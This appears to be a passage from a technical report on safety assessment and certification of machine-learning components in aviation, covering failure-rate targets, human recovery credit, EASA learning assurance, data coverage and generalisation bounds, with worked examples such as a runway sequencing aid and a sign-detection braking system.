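The safety case may claim credit for human recovery only if all five answers are yes. If any answer is no, the analyst should treat the failure as one that nobody will catch. The developer can then change the design, for example by adding an alert or limiting the traffic, and repeat the assessment.

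If the Collins tool recommends a poor cruising level, the answers to these questions are favourable. The pilot can compare the advice with the flight plan, needs a controller's clearance before changing level, and usually has plenty of time. For the missed conflict in the time budget, the answers to the first and fourth questions are unfavourable, because nothing draws the controller's attention to the conflict and the response takes too long. The provider therefore cannot claim credit for the controller for that failure, even though a qualified controller is sitting at the screen.

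Trials have limits as evidence. A failure is a real surprise to a participant only once, which is a good reason to have it occur only once per person, as Bowden and colleagues did. This makes large samples expensive. Suppose that 60 controllers each face one unexpected failure and all of them recover (illustrative numbers). The highest true failure rate p that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from

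(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.049.

So nearly one controller in 20 could still fail to recover. To show in the same way that fewer than one in 1,000 would fail, a trial would need about 3,000 controllers, all of whom recovered. The guidance for aircraft systems lets an analyst assume that the crew always recovers, which no realistic trial could establish. An analyst should make this assumption only for failures that show unmistakable signs, need a simple response and leave far more time than the slowest participant needed.

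## Finding the hazards and setting the required failure rate

The judgement about recovery helps set the highest rate at which the AI component may fail. To calculate this rate, the analyst identifies what can go wrong in the operation and how often each outcome may occur, allows for any recovery by people, and converts the result into an error rate that a developer can compare with test results.

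### Hazards of a learned function

A trained model can stop working or malfunction like any other equipment, but it malfunctions in ways that people who are used to conventional equipment may not look for.

Suppose a model predicts when each arriving aircraft will land, and a controller uses the predictions to fit departures into the gaps. In an unusually strong tailwind, the model predicts that an aircraft will land in 140 seconds, but it will actually land in 110 (illustrative numbers). The prediction is plausible, so the controller may clear a departure into a gap that is too short.

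A model's performance can also degrade unnoticed while the equipment still passes its self-tests. The model's weights stay the same, but operating conditions move away from those in the training data, perhaps because an airline brings in a new aircraft type or the airport changes its approach procedure. EASA advises regulators to ask applicants how they will detect this drift once a system is in service.

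Advice can be unstable even when each piece of it is acceptable. If two landing sequences are almost equally good, a two-second change in one prediction can reverse the recommendation, and the next update can reverse it again. A controller who has already cleared an aircraft based on the first sequence then has to work out whether the clearance is still safe. An analyst who looks only for wrong outputs will miss this hazard.

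Finally, a model's errors tend to cluster. A worn part may fail on any flight, but a model that misreads a sign in low sun will probably misread it for every aircraft that taxis past that afternoon. Installing a second copy of the model does not help, because both copies will make the same mistake, which is known as a common-cause failure.

The analyst should describe each hazard by its effect on the operation, such as "a departing aircraft enters the runway when an arriving aircraft is too close." "The predicted landing time is 30 seconds late" is a model error that can lead to this hazard, but other errors, including human ones, can lead to it too.

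### The HUCAN assessment cycle

Whether a prediction error matters depends on the weather, the traffic and what the controller happens to be doing. HUCAN, a European research project on the approval of highly automated air traffic systems, developed a method that examines these combinations. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, set out its seven steps:

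1. Agree on the objectives, scope and criteria of the assessment.
2. Describe the whole operation, including people, procedures and other equipment.
3. Identify the conditions that vary.
4. Construct critical scenarios from those conditions.
5. Assess how the system performs in the scenarios.
6. Compare the combined results with the criteria.
7. If the results are too uncertain to support a decision, improve the data or methods and repeat the assessment.

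The varying conditions in the third step include faults, rare events such as extreme weather, and ordinary variation such as normal sensor error, a pilot who is slow to line up or a controller who has just taken over a shift. In the fourth step, the analysts choose a dangerous outcome, such as two aircraft coming too close on the runway, and work out which conditions could combine to produce it. A combination may be dangerous even if each condition is within its normal range.

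The assessment covers up to ten areas of performance, including safety, human factors, security and liability. The assessors rate each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and give it more than one rating if they cannot decide. The assumptions behind an acceptable result then become requirements. For example, if the analysts assumed a failure rate for a communication link, that rate becomes the maximum allowed for the real link.

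The cycle helps establish what an AI component has to achieve, but it does not show that the component was trained well. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues note in *HUCAN* that the project's collection of assessment methods leaves out learning assurance because other researchers had already developed many methods for it.

### A sequencing aid at Alicante

Stroeve and colleagues tried the cycle on the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a prototype for tower controllers at Alicante, a busy Spanish airport with one runway. A trained model predicts the landing time of each arriving aircraft. Conventional optimisation software then uses the predictions to propose an order for arrivals and departures. The developers trained the model on about 1,000 hours of simulator sessions, containing roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures.

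When ISA changes the proposed order, the affected strips on the controller's display blink. The controller accepts the change by following it or rejects it by clearing the aircraft in a different order. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order remains on the display.

In one of the critical scenarios, an arriving aircraft is first in the order and a departing aircraft is waiting. ISA calculates that there is time for the departure to go first and swaps the two. The controller is distracted by something near the runway and misses the blinking. Slightly confused, the controller hesitates, then clears the departure in line with the displayed order. By now the arriving aircraft is close, and its crew has to abandon the landing and go around. An error in the predicted landing time would make the gap even smaller.

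In another scenario, the controller disagrees with a swap and lets the departure go first as planned. This avoids a needless delay if ISA's prediction was wrong, but the arriving crew may have to go around if it was right. A safety case can therefore take no credit for the controller's freedom to reject advice unless the controller can tell good advice from bad.

The developers looked for further hazards in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a group uses guide words to imagine how each step of a task could go wrong. Six people, including three tower controllers who had used ISA in a simulator, spent a day on it. With the guide word "not done", they imagined ISA failing to detect a fast aircraft catching up with the traffic ahead. They expected the controller to notice and reorder the traffic, perhaps a little late, and saw no safety consequence. With "other than", they imagined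 a false alarm about a fast aircraft. They judged this more serious because it could lead to a dangerous traffic order and damage trust in the tool. Their suggestions included a short delay before ISA reorders traffic and a limit of three strips per change, which would also make unstable advice less of a problem.

The controllers finished the day confident that they could compensate for the failures they had identified. They were claiming credit for human recovery that nobody had tested. Bowden and colleagues' experimental results for the highlighter suggest that a missed catch-up may be more dangerous than the group thought. Eight controllers later used ISA in a realistic simulation with up to 40 movements (landings and take-offs) an hour and valued it as an extra safety net, but their ability to detect its errors remained untested.

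Stroeve and colleagues therefore left open whether the safety rating should be tolerable or acceptable. They suggest inserting wrong advice into future simulations, checking the landing predictions against real traffic, and building a computer model of the runway, its controllers and its pilots to estimate how often ISA would contribute to a runway incursion. ISA has not entered service, and the assessment did not produce the failure rates a developer would need to design for the hazards it identified.

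### The cost of losing recovery credit

Aircraft safety assessors take the crew's ability to compensate for a failure into account when they classify its severity. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives an example based on an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A camera and a neural network detect No Entry signs, and the system alerts the crew if the aircraft is approaching a prohibited area. Because pilots already look out for these signs, the alert is only an additional protection, and the safety assessment classes its failure as minor, with a permitted frequency of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

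If a safety case cannot count on the crew to correct a failure, that failure can move up several severity classes. When a failure is major if the pilots correct it but catastrophic if they do not, the target changes from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. In the illustrative fleet of 1,000 aircraft, this lowers the allowed rate from 30 such failures a year to one about every 330 years.

The severity classes make credit for crew recovery close to all or nothing. Even if a crew recovers 99 times out of 100, the target failure rate is not set between those of two classes. An analyst who has used the crew's response to choose a lower class also must not multiply the failure rate by the probability of crew error, because that would count the same recovery twice.

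In air traffic practice, the analyst can treat the controller as a barrier with a probability of failing. An accident then requires the machine to fail and the controller not to recover:

accident rate = machine failure rate × probability that the controller fails to recover

Suppose that the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour and that the controller fails to recover once in 100 times (illustrative numbers). The machine may then fail at a rate of

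10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour.

If the controller cannot recover from a failure, the probability of not recovering is 1, so the machine alone has to meet the target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The required average time between machine failures rises from 100,000 hours to 10 million.

The analyst can take credit for human recovery only as far as the evidence supports it. The illustrative trial with 60 controllers could not rule out a probability of about 1 in 20 that a controller fails to recover. At that probability, the machine may fail at a rate of no more than 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, one-fifth of the rate allowed under the assumption of 1 in 100. To support 1 in 100 in the same way, about 300 controllers would each have to recover from a surprise failure.

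An average probability of recovery can also conceal the failures that matter most. Suppose that nine out of ten machine failures are obvious, and controllers fail to recover from only one in 1,000 of these. The tenth is a plausible wrong answer that nobody catches (again illustrative). The overall probability of no recovery is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009,

so the machine may fail only about once in a million hours. Over 99% of the remaining risk comes from the plausible errors. It makes more sense to give them their own, stricter limit than to spend money making obvious failures rarer.

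The probability must also apply to the situations in which the machine fails. If the model makes most of its errors in thunderstorms, when controllers are already busy rerouting traffic, a recovery rate measured on a calm day is too optimistic. And if the controller would check the advice on a display fed by the same faulty data, the advice and the check can both fail for the same reason, so multiplying their failure probabilities underestimates the chance that both fail.

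### From failures per hour to errors per image

A limit per hour does not yet tell a developer how accurate the model has to be. The analyst has to know how often the operation depends on the model. At 40 movements an hour, the traffic level in the ISA simulation, a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour allows

10⁻⁵ ÷ 40 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per movement,

or one dangerous failure in 4 million landings and take-offs. Without credit for the controller, it would be one in 400 million.

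The unit of the original target also matters. If the target is per flight hour and a sector holds 12 aircraft on average (an illustrative number), each hour of sector operation contains 12 flight hours, so a failure rate per hour of sector operation is 12 times as large as the same rate per flight hour.

Pai extends the conversion to single images for the braking system. Over a four-hour flight, the limit of 10⁻³ per hour permits 4 × 10⁻³ failures. Other parts of the system can fail too, so the safety assessment allots only a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to the model missing a sign. An aircraft passes two No Entry signs per flight on average, so the limit for each encounter is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000.

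Pai's system has several chances to detect each sign. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. The system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away, so it has about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to raise the alert. It examines 12 images in this time and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, so it misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more.

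Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images were independent, the probability of missing the sign altogether would follow from the binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images the network gets wrong. With p = 0.124, the formula gives almost exactly 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai leaves some margin by requiring p to be 0.1 or less. At p = 0.1 the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so in theory a system whose network gets one image in ten wrong can overlook only about one sign in 20,000.

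Pai corrects an earlier assessment of the same system that used a different distribution. That assessment required only five detections and accepted a miss rate of 0.19 per image. With these figures, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ that the system misses a sign, which is twice the limit.

The calculation also departs from normal practice by assigning a failure probability to something that behaves like software. A locked network does not fail at random. Pai's justification is that the images vary. Some fraction of the images that an aircraft encounters in service are ones the network gets wrong, and that fraction is its failure probability. In symbols,

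P(failure) = Σ 1(x) P(x),

where P(x) is the probability of encountering input x, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The failure probability thus belongs to the model and its surroundings together. The same network has a different failure probability at an airport with more fog.

The weak point is the assumption that the errors are independent. Twelve pictures taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light. If the network misses the sign in the first picture because of glare, it will probably miss it in the others too. In the extreme case, all 12 results are always the same, and the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

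A stricter target shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose we change Pai's example so that the alert is the only protection and its failure is catastrophic. With the same shares, the limit per sign would fall by a factor of a million, to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The formula would still allow the network to miss about 1.6% of images, but it is not credible that such a network would overlook only one sign in 5 billion.

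Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the formula only to set requirements, not to verify them. The developer must check the finished system on realistic image sequences against every requirement, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. This approach is sound as long as the limit per sign still applies, because a developer who checked only the error rate per image could meet that requirement and still have a dangerous system.

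Pai also assumes that the camera works and that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign. The calculation leaves out false alerts, which Pai notes makes the requirements too optimistic. Confirming a sign after fewer detections would reduce missed signs but probably cause more false alerts, and pilots who get many false alerts may start to ignore them. A complete set of requirements therefore needs limits on both missed signs and false alerts.

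### Why average accuracy is not a failure rate

Developers usually report how well a model performs on average over a test set. Suppose that a network misses 5% of images in normal light and 60% in low sun, and that low sun affects one encounter in 100 (illustrative numbers). Its average miss rate is

0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0555,

comfortably below Pai's limit of 0.1. Now apply the rule of six detections in 12 images. Even if the images in each encounter are otherwise independent, the system misses about two thirds of the signs it meets in low sun. Overall it misses about one sign in 150, which is 33 times the limit. Nearly all the missed signs come from 1% of encounters, and a developer who looked only at the average would not know.

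The mix of cases in the test set can also make accuracy misleading. If only one image in 100 contains another aircraft, a traffic detector that always reports an empty sky is 99% accurate but useless. Accuracy also weights all errors equally, although a missed aircraft half a mile away is far more dangerous than one ten miles away.

A small error rate can also produce many errors. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a model with 99.9% accuracy gets 36 images wrong every hour. This is more likely to be acceptable if the errors are scattered, so that the next image corrects each one, than if they occur together while the aircraft approaches one obstacle.

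A developer can measure the average error rate fairly easily, but demonstrating a rate as low as 10⁻⁷ per hour is much harder. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to estimate the average to within 0.012, with at most one chance in 1,000 of a larger error. Successive frames of one video are not independent, so a developer using video would need more than 26,393 frames. The test data must also include enough of the rare conditions in which errors cluster.

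### Absolute targets and "no worse than today"

The calculations so far began with an absolute target, a fixed limit on how often something may happen. A relative target instead requires the changed operation to be at least as safe as the existing one. Stroeve and colleagues used relative criteria for ISA and compared each area of performance with current tower operations.

A relative target suits air traffic control, where a provider changes a working system and may already have years of incident reports. It also accounts for errors that people make today. Suppose, for illustration, that controllers without a tool create ten dangerous sequences in every 100,000 landings. A new tool prevents six of them but causes three of its own. The total falls to seven, so the operation is safer. An analyst who counted only the tool's failures would miss this improvement.

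The comparison can still go wrong. The provider may not know today's rate, since controllers correct many errors before anyone reports them. The total can fall while one group fares worse, for example if the three new dangerous sequences all involve small aircraft that were rare in the developers' data. If the tool lets the airport handle twice as many flights, the same risk per flight means twice as many accidents. For an operation with no present-day equivalent, such as a city full of air taxis, the analyst has no current rate to use for comparison.

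Absolute targets avoid these problems, and they let a manufacturer divide a limit among many parts. They also make a useful new function harder to approve, because its benefits do not count toward meeting the target. Some safety regimes add a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking any further measure whose cost is not out of proportion to the risk it removes. This duty cannot replace a limit, because a developer may have done everything practicable with today's technology and still have a model that is too dangerous to use.

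An air navigation provider should generally apply both a relative target and an absolute limit to an AI component. The relative target shows whether the change is worth making. The absolute limit applies separately to each failure from which people cannot recover, so that the provider does not overlook a serious new hazard because the average is good.

### Net safety benefit

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for the accidents it prevents. EASA's latest draft guidance proposes a "net safety benefit", under which an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could have the required assurance level reduced by one. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a set floor, and a dedicated EASA board would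 judge each application.

Excessive certification demands can lead to deaths. If a warning system is too expensive to certify, aircraft fly without it and have accidents it would have prevented. In its September 2026 paper, EASA wrote that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. It also wrote that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". These positions are compatible if the operation as a whole becomes safer, but the applicant must then prove the benefit.

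That proof may be hard to provide. The benefit exists only if the system works as well as the applicant says, and a lower assurance level means less evidence that it does. Experiments by Metzger and Parasuraman also suggest that people change how they work when they have a tool. A benefit calculated only from the tool's successes would leave out the conflicts that controllers stop catching themselves.

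The draft would also let applicants collect data in "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside the real operation. This could show how often the system's output is right in real conditions, but if nobody acts on the output, it cannot show how pilots or controllers would come to rely on the system.

A one-level reduction for net safety benefit could also cancel the increase in rigour required when people cannot recover from a failure. Suppose a function is at level C because the crew would catch its failures. If the applicant finds that the crew cannot do so, the function moves up to level B, which the first edition of the machine learning standard will not cover. The reduction would return it to level C, so applicants would have a strong incentive to claim a benefit in exactly these cases.

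The proposal is most convincing for a system that adds a warning where none exists and leaves the crew's other tasks and sources of information unchanged. If such a system fails silently, the crew is roughly where it would have been without the system, provided the crew has not come to depend on the warning. The proposal is much less convincing for a system that takes over work from a person, because the people who used to catch errors may no longer be able to. In that case, the board should expect the applicant to count the system's failures at their full rate, with no credit for human recovery, and to show that the operation is still safer than before.

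## Showing that the model has learned its function within stated limits

A limit such as one missed sign in 5,000 is meaningful only for stated conditions. Learning assurance therefore starts by describing the operation and ends by testing the finished model on the type of computer that will run it in service.

### From the operation to the AI component's domain

EASA asks the developer for three descriptions. The concept of operations describes the system from its users' point of view. It covers who they are, what they want to achieve, and which tasks they leave to the system. Its scenarios must include some in which the system is outside its intended conditions. The operational domain lists the conditions in which the whole system should work. The operational design domain lists the conditions for the AI component alone, in more detail, and guides the choice of data.

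*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that the car industry uses "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle system. The term can therefore mislead engineers who move between the two fields. Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed a method for writing the three descriptions because EASA sets objectives for them but does not explain how to meet them.

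To define the operational domain, the developer sorts conditions into scenery, such as the type of airspace; environment, such as weather and radio links; and dynamic elements, meaning the aircraft. The developer then lists the conditions in a table, where each row includes or excludes one condition and gives its range. The method treats any condition missing from the table as irrelevant, so the developer has to check that the missing conditions are irrelevant.

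The developer then keeps the rows that affect the AI component's task, converting some into the quantities the component receives. The developer also adds the characteristics of the sensors and searches standards and existing data sets for conditions missing from the table. Two new columns record how often each value should occur and which sensor supplies it. Finally, subject experts review the table for errors and omissions.

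### A domain for collision avoidance

Werner and colleagues applied the method to PYCASX, a research system modelled on the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems. ACAS X takes its advice from precalculated data that are hard to fit into the memory of certified avionics. PYCASX uses neural networks to reproduce the data in less space. One of its networks, VCAS, advises the pilot on climbing and descending. These are the main rows of its operational design domain:

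| Parameter | Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace | Class C, free routes | Concept of operations |
| Flight rules | Instrument and visual | Concept of operations |
| Type of both aircraft | Aeroplane | Concept of operations |
| Vertical rate of each aircraft | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | GPS for the pilot's own aircraft, radio broadcast for the other |
| Altitude difference | −10,000 to 10,000 ft | Calculated from the vertical rates and the time |
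| Time until loss of separation | 0 to 60 s | Calculated from positions and speeds |
| Vertical rate the pilot's aircraft can achieve | At least 2,000 ft/min | Needed to follow the advice |
| Pilot reaction time | 0 s | Assumption |
| GPS error | None | Assumption |

PYCASX as a whole may operate between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but these altitudes are not in the table because VCAS uses only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. The limit on that difference follows from other rows, since two aircraft moving towards each other's altitude at 5,000 feet per minute each close 10,000 feet in 60 seconds.

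The last two rows would not be acceptable in a safety case for a real aircraft. The reaction time of zero follows earlier research, but if two aircraft are converging vertically at 3,000 feet per minute, a pilot who takes 5 seconds to respond loses 250 feet of vertical separation (illustrative numbers). Werner and colleagues set the GPS error to zero because GPS is accurate and large errors have uncommon causes, such as solar storms, but this leaves out deliberate jamming and spoofing.

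MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, described an earlier domain for the same kind of system. It used six parameters for horizontal collision avoidance: the time to loss of separation, the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. EASA lists the project's subjects as generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness, and planned to use the results to complete its guidance on what evidence it would accept.

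Werner and colleagues judge that six parameters are too few. MLEAP's domain does not specify how fast the aircraft can turn, although this may change which manoeuvre is best. It does not restrict the type of aircraft, so the training data could include helicopters. It also omits units and the distributions that EASA requires. Because the units are missing, Werner and colleagues interpret the top speed of 1,200 as feet per minute, which is about 12 knots. The intended unit must be feet per second, which makes the top speed about 710 knots.

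### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which descends from requirements to code and rises through testing. EASA's W-shaped process adds a second V for the data and the training. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, applies the W only at the level of individual items, to the AI component. Engineers at the aircraft and system levels work as before.

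1. **Requirements.** The developer converts the failure limit and the domain into requirements for the component. For VCAS, these would include how often its advice may differ from the precalculated data and how quickly it must respond.
2. **Data management.** The developer collects, labels and checks the data, then divides them into three sets.
3. **Training.** The training set determines the weights. The developer uses the validation set to compare design choices, such as the number of layers.
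4. **Verification of the trained model.** The developer measures its performance on the test set, which must have played no part in training or design.
5. **Implementation.** The developer converts the model to run on the avionics computer, perhaps by rounding its weights from 32 bits to 8.
6. **Verification of the implemented model.** The developer repeats the tests on that computer, and also measures memory use and response time.

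People independent of the training team then check the data and the learning process, and the component returns to conventional system testing.

The tests in the sixth step are needed in addition to those in the fourth because rounding can change a decision. Suppose a collision avoidance network scores each possible piece of advice and the system chooses the one with the highest score. If "climb" scores 0.512 and "descend" scores 0.511 (illustrative numbers), a rounding error of 0.002 can reverse the advice, even if the average difference between the two versions of the model is tiny. The developer therefore has to compare the decisions as well as the scores.

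After a failed test, the developer returns to an earlier step, often to collect more data. If the developer adds the failed test cases to the training set, those cases can no longer serve as independent evidence, and the next round of testing needs new ones.

### Are the data complete?

Data are complete if they include every relevant part of the domain. EASA's guidance calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" but leaves the method open. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose one and try it on a vertical collision avoidance system. They divide each parameter into small ranges and count the combinations that contain at least one test:

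coverage = combinations with at least one test ÷ combinations required

Coverage is sufficient only when it equals 1. This is demanding even for a simple function. With 100 ranges for the altitude difference, 32 for each aircraft's vertical rate and 60 for the time remaining, there are

100 × 32 × 32 × 60 = 6.1 million combinations.

The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work. Even if every row fell into a different combination of parameter ranges, the data would cover less than a third of the combinations. Each new parameter with ten ranges multiplies the number of combinations by ten.

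Developers can use physical limits to rule out many of these combinations. In this study, neither aircraft climbs or descends faster than 3,200 feet per minute, so two aircraft can close at most about 530 feet vertically in 5 seconds. A pair 1,500 feet apart with 5 seconds left cannot collide, so that case needs no test. Stefani and colleagues cut the number of combinations by roughly 60% by removing those that were impossible or not critical. They kept every combination whose relevance was uncertain. The method then lists the gaps, and the developer runs new simulations to fill them. A developer who also wants to leave out possible but very unlikely combinations needs the authority's agreement.

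The coverage result depends on how finely the developer divides each parameter. Stefani and colleagues use a single range for the other aircraft's vertical rate in their adjusted grid, which leaves 192,000 combinations of the other three parameters. A test set could then reach full coverage even if the other aircraft flew level in every test.

Even with a fine grid, one correct answer is weak evidence that the model is correct for other inputs in the same cell. Coverage helps find gaps in the data, but the developer still needs other evidence that the model behaves correctly where data exist.

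### Are the data representative?

A dataset is representative if each condition occurs in it about as often as in service. Representativeness can conflict with completeness. If low sun affects one encounter in 100, a representative set of 1,000 encounters contains only about ten of these, too few to measure performance in low sun.

The developer can collect extra examples of rare conditions and correct for this in the calculation:

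overall error = Σ P(j) × E(j)

P(j) is how often condition j occurs in service, and E(j) is the model's error rate in that condition. The network from the previous section misses 5% of images in normal light and 60% in low sun. If half the test images have low sun, the unweighted average is 32.5%. Weighting the two rates by how often each condition occurs in service gives the 5.55% calculated earlier. The developer still needs the separate result for low sun.

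The developer checks whether the test data are representative by comparing them with recordings from the intended operation. The data can match the recordings on each parameter separately but still lack some combinations. For example, a data set may contain many pictures of snow and many of low sun, but none of a snowy runway in low sun.

Simulation can supply cases that are too rare or dangerous to record, but the developer then has to show that the simulator is realistic. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) develops such an argument, still unfinished, for a digital twin (a computer model) of en route airspace in the United Kingdom. It uses EASA's guidance for the AI parts, partly because British rules are likely to be similar.

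### Labels and independent tests

A label is the answer the developer treats as correct. VCAS learns from precalculated advice, so its labels contain no mistakes from manual labelling, although any flaw in the original calculation carries over to them. People usually have to mark each aircraft or sign in camera images by hand, so those labels can contain such mistakes.

Label errors limit what a test can show. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make mistakes 1% of the time. Label errors that hide a model's mistakes are more dangerous. If a distant aircraft is so faint that both the labeller and the model miss it, the test counts the model's answer as correct.

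One way to estimate how many objects nobody marked is to have two people label the same images independently. Suppose that one finds 900 aircraft, the other finds 800, and 750 appear on both lists (illustrative numbers). Together they found 950. If each was equally likely to spot any aircraft, the estimated total is

900 × 800 ÷ 750 = 960,

so both missed about ten. The true number is probably higher, because an aircraft that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other too.

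A developer can easily make the test set dependent on the training set by accident. If frames from a video are assigned at random to training and testing, nearly every test frame will be almost identical to a training frame, and the model can do well by memorising the scene. A better method is to divide the data by whole flights, or by airport if the system must work at airports that are not in the training data.

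Repeated testing also makes the test set less independent of the model. If 20 inadequate versions of a model each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 64%. A developer should therefore keep the final test set away from the training team and record every use of it.

### Generalisation and its bounds

A model generalises well if it performs about as well on new data as on its training data. The generalisation gap is the difference between its error rate in operation and its error rate in training:

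gap = E(operation) − E(training)

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists quantifiable bounds on generalisation among the evidence that EASA expects. The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For one model chosen in advance and tested on n examples, the probability that the test understates the true error rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

Training complicates this, because it uses the examples to choose among a huge number of possible models, and some of these may fit the examples by luck. If there are M possible models, the probability that at least one of them looks too good by more than ε is at most M × e^(−2nε²). Setting this probability to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

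E(operation) ≤ E(training) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The model's output on each example must be scored as right or wrong, or at least given an error between 0 and 1. The examples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the data in service, and the developer must fix the set of possible models before looking at the examples. Werner and colleagues stress the condition that the distributions match, which is why EASA wants the operational design domain to include distributions as well as ranges.

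For a neural network, the bound is usually too loose to use. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each can take 2^320,000 forms. With a million training examples and δ = 0.001, the last term of the bound is 0.33, so a network that made no errors in training could still be wrong a third of the time in service. With a million weights, the term rises to 3.3, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. The developer would need about 1.1 billion examples to bring the term below 0.01 for the smaller network.

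The bound is loose because it allows for the worst of these possible networks, including ones that training would almost never produce. Some bounds are tighter because they take account of the training method or the size of the weights, but they need more assumptions and can still be too loose to show that the network meets a safety target.

A separate test set gives a much better result because the model is fixed before the test begins, so M equals 1. If both overestimates and underestimates of the error rate count, Hoeffding's inequality gives 26,393 images, the same number Pai calculated for estimating the braking system's error rate to within 0.012.

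Even this inequality is inefficient for rare errors. Suppose that a developer wants 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000. With Hoeffding's inequality, this would take about 37 million independent encounters without a miss. The binomial calculation used earlier for trials with controllers needs only about 15,000:

(1 − 0.0002)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 15,000.

The difference comes entirely from the mathematics, so the choice of bound can determine whether a test programme is affordable. To show a rate of no more than one failure in 10 million hours, though, even the binomial calculation requires about 30 million hours of testing without a failure, or 3,400 years.

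Testing at the scale that severe failures require is impossible, so the developer has to add other evidence or protection. Collision avoidance is unusual because its precalculated data are finite, so a developer can check the network against every entry and store corrections for the ones it gets wrong. Werner and colleagues describe this arrangement, called a Safety Net, as lossless compression. It would not work for a camera system, because nobody can list every possible view of a runway.

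A model that predicts a number also needs a definition of error. A landing-time predictor could be wrong by 5 seconds on average and still be wrong by 30 seconds often enough to cause trouble. Dalla Corte proposes using the exceedance rate, the share of predictions whose error exceeds a set threshold. Each prediction then either passes or fails, so the bounds above apply. Dalla Corte also proposes separate requirements for a global metric, a local metric and an operational tolerance, so that a good overall result is not enough on its own.

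### What EASA's proposed rules would require

The proposed rules in NPA 2025-07 follow the concept paper closely. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, names Issue 02 of the concept paper as the basis for the rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised learning, which uses labelled training examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled ones.

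EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define each AI system's operational domain and show that the training, validation and test data represent it accurately. They would also have to keep the data sets independent, trace where the data came from, control their quality and label them where necessary. They would set measurable performance indicators and keep records that investigators can use after an incident. The developer could improve a model offline and release the new version through a controlled change.

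The amount of evidence needed would depend on the system's level of authority and how much harm its failure could cause. A Level 1 tool with minor failure effects would need less evidence than a Level 2 system with major ones. Issue 02 has a chapter on adjusting its objectives in this way.

EASA would apply the same principle to AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose, if someone independently checks everything it produces. If safety work relies on unchecked output, the tool needs qualification to a degree that reflects the risk. The principle would apply to software that labels training images automatically, because a systematic mistake in the labels could pass into the model.

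### The Air Sight case study

A trial at level D shows how uneven the evidence can be even for a low-stakes function. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) assessed Air Sight, an experimental system that identifies military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. They fine-tuned YOLOv8, a widely used object detection network, on a public image dataset.

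The researchers classified Air Sight by its assurance level, its level of authority (2A) and the complexity of its model, then used these classes to weight their checks. Some checks were automatic, such as tests for changes in the data, and people carried out others, such as reviews of the documentation. No regulator took part in the scoring.

| Area | Score out of 100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Development, including data quality | 78.2 | 30% |
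| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 35% |
| Quality assurance, including monitoring and usability | 52.5 | 20% |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 15% |
| Overall | 74.7 | |

Sridhar and colleagues call the overall score "moderate assurance" and conclude that Air Sight meets the criteria for level D, but the individual findings support a more cautious view. Some images had no record of the lighting or weather, so nobody could check whether the data covered these conditions adequately. Users struggled to interpret the system's decisions when the scene changed quickly. Monitoring showed that the mix of vehicles had shifted, with vehicle types and conditions that were missing from the original data.

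When the researchers added noise to the images, the system found 75% of the vehicles, and 79% of its detections were correct. They ran this test on the validation set, which developers normally use to tune the model, so a separate test set would have given stronger evidence.

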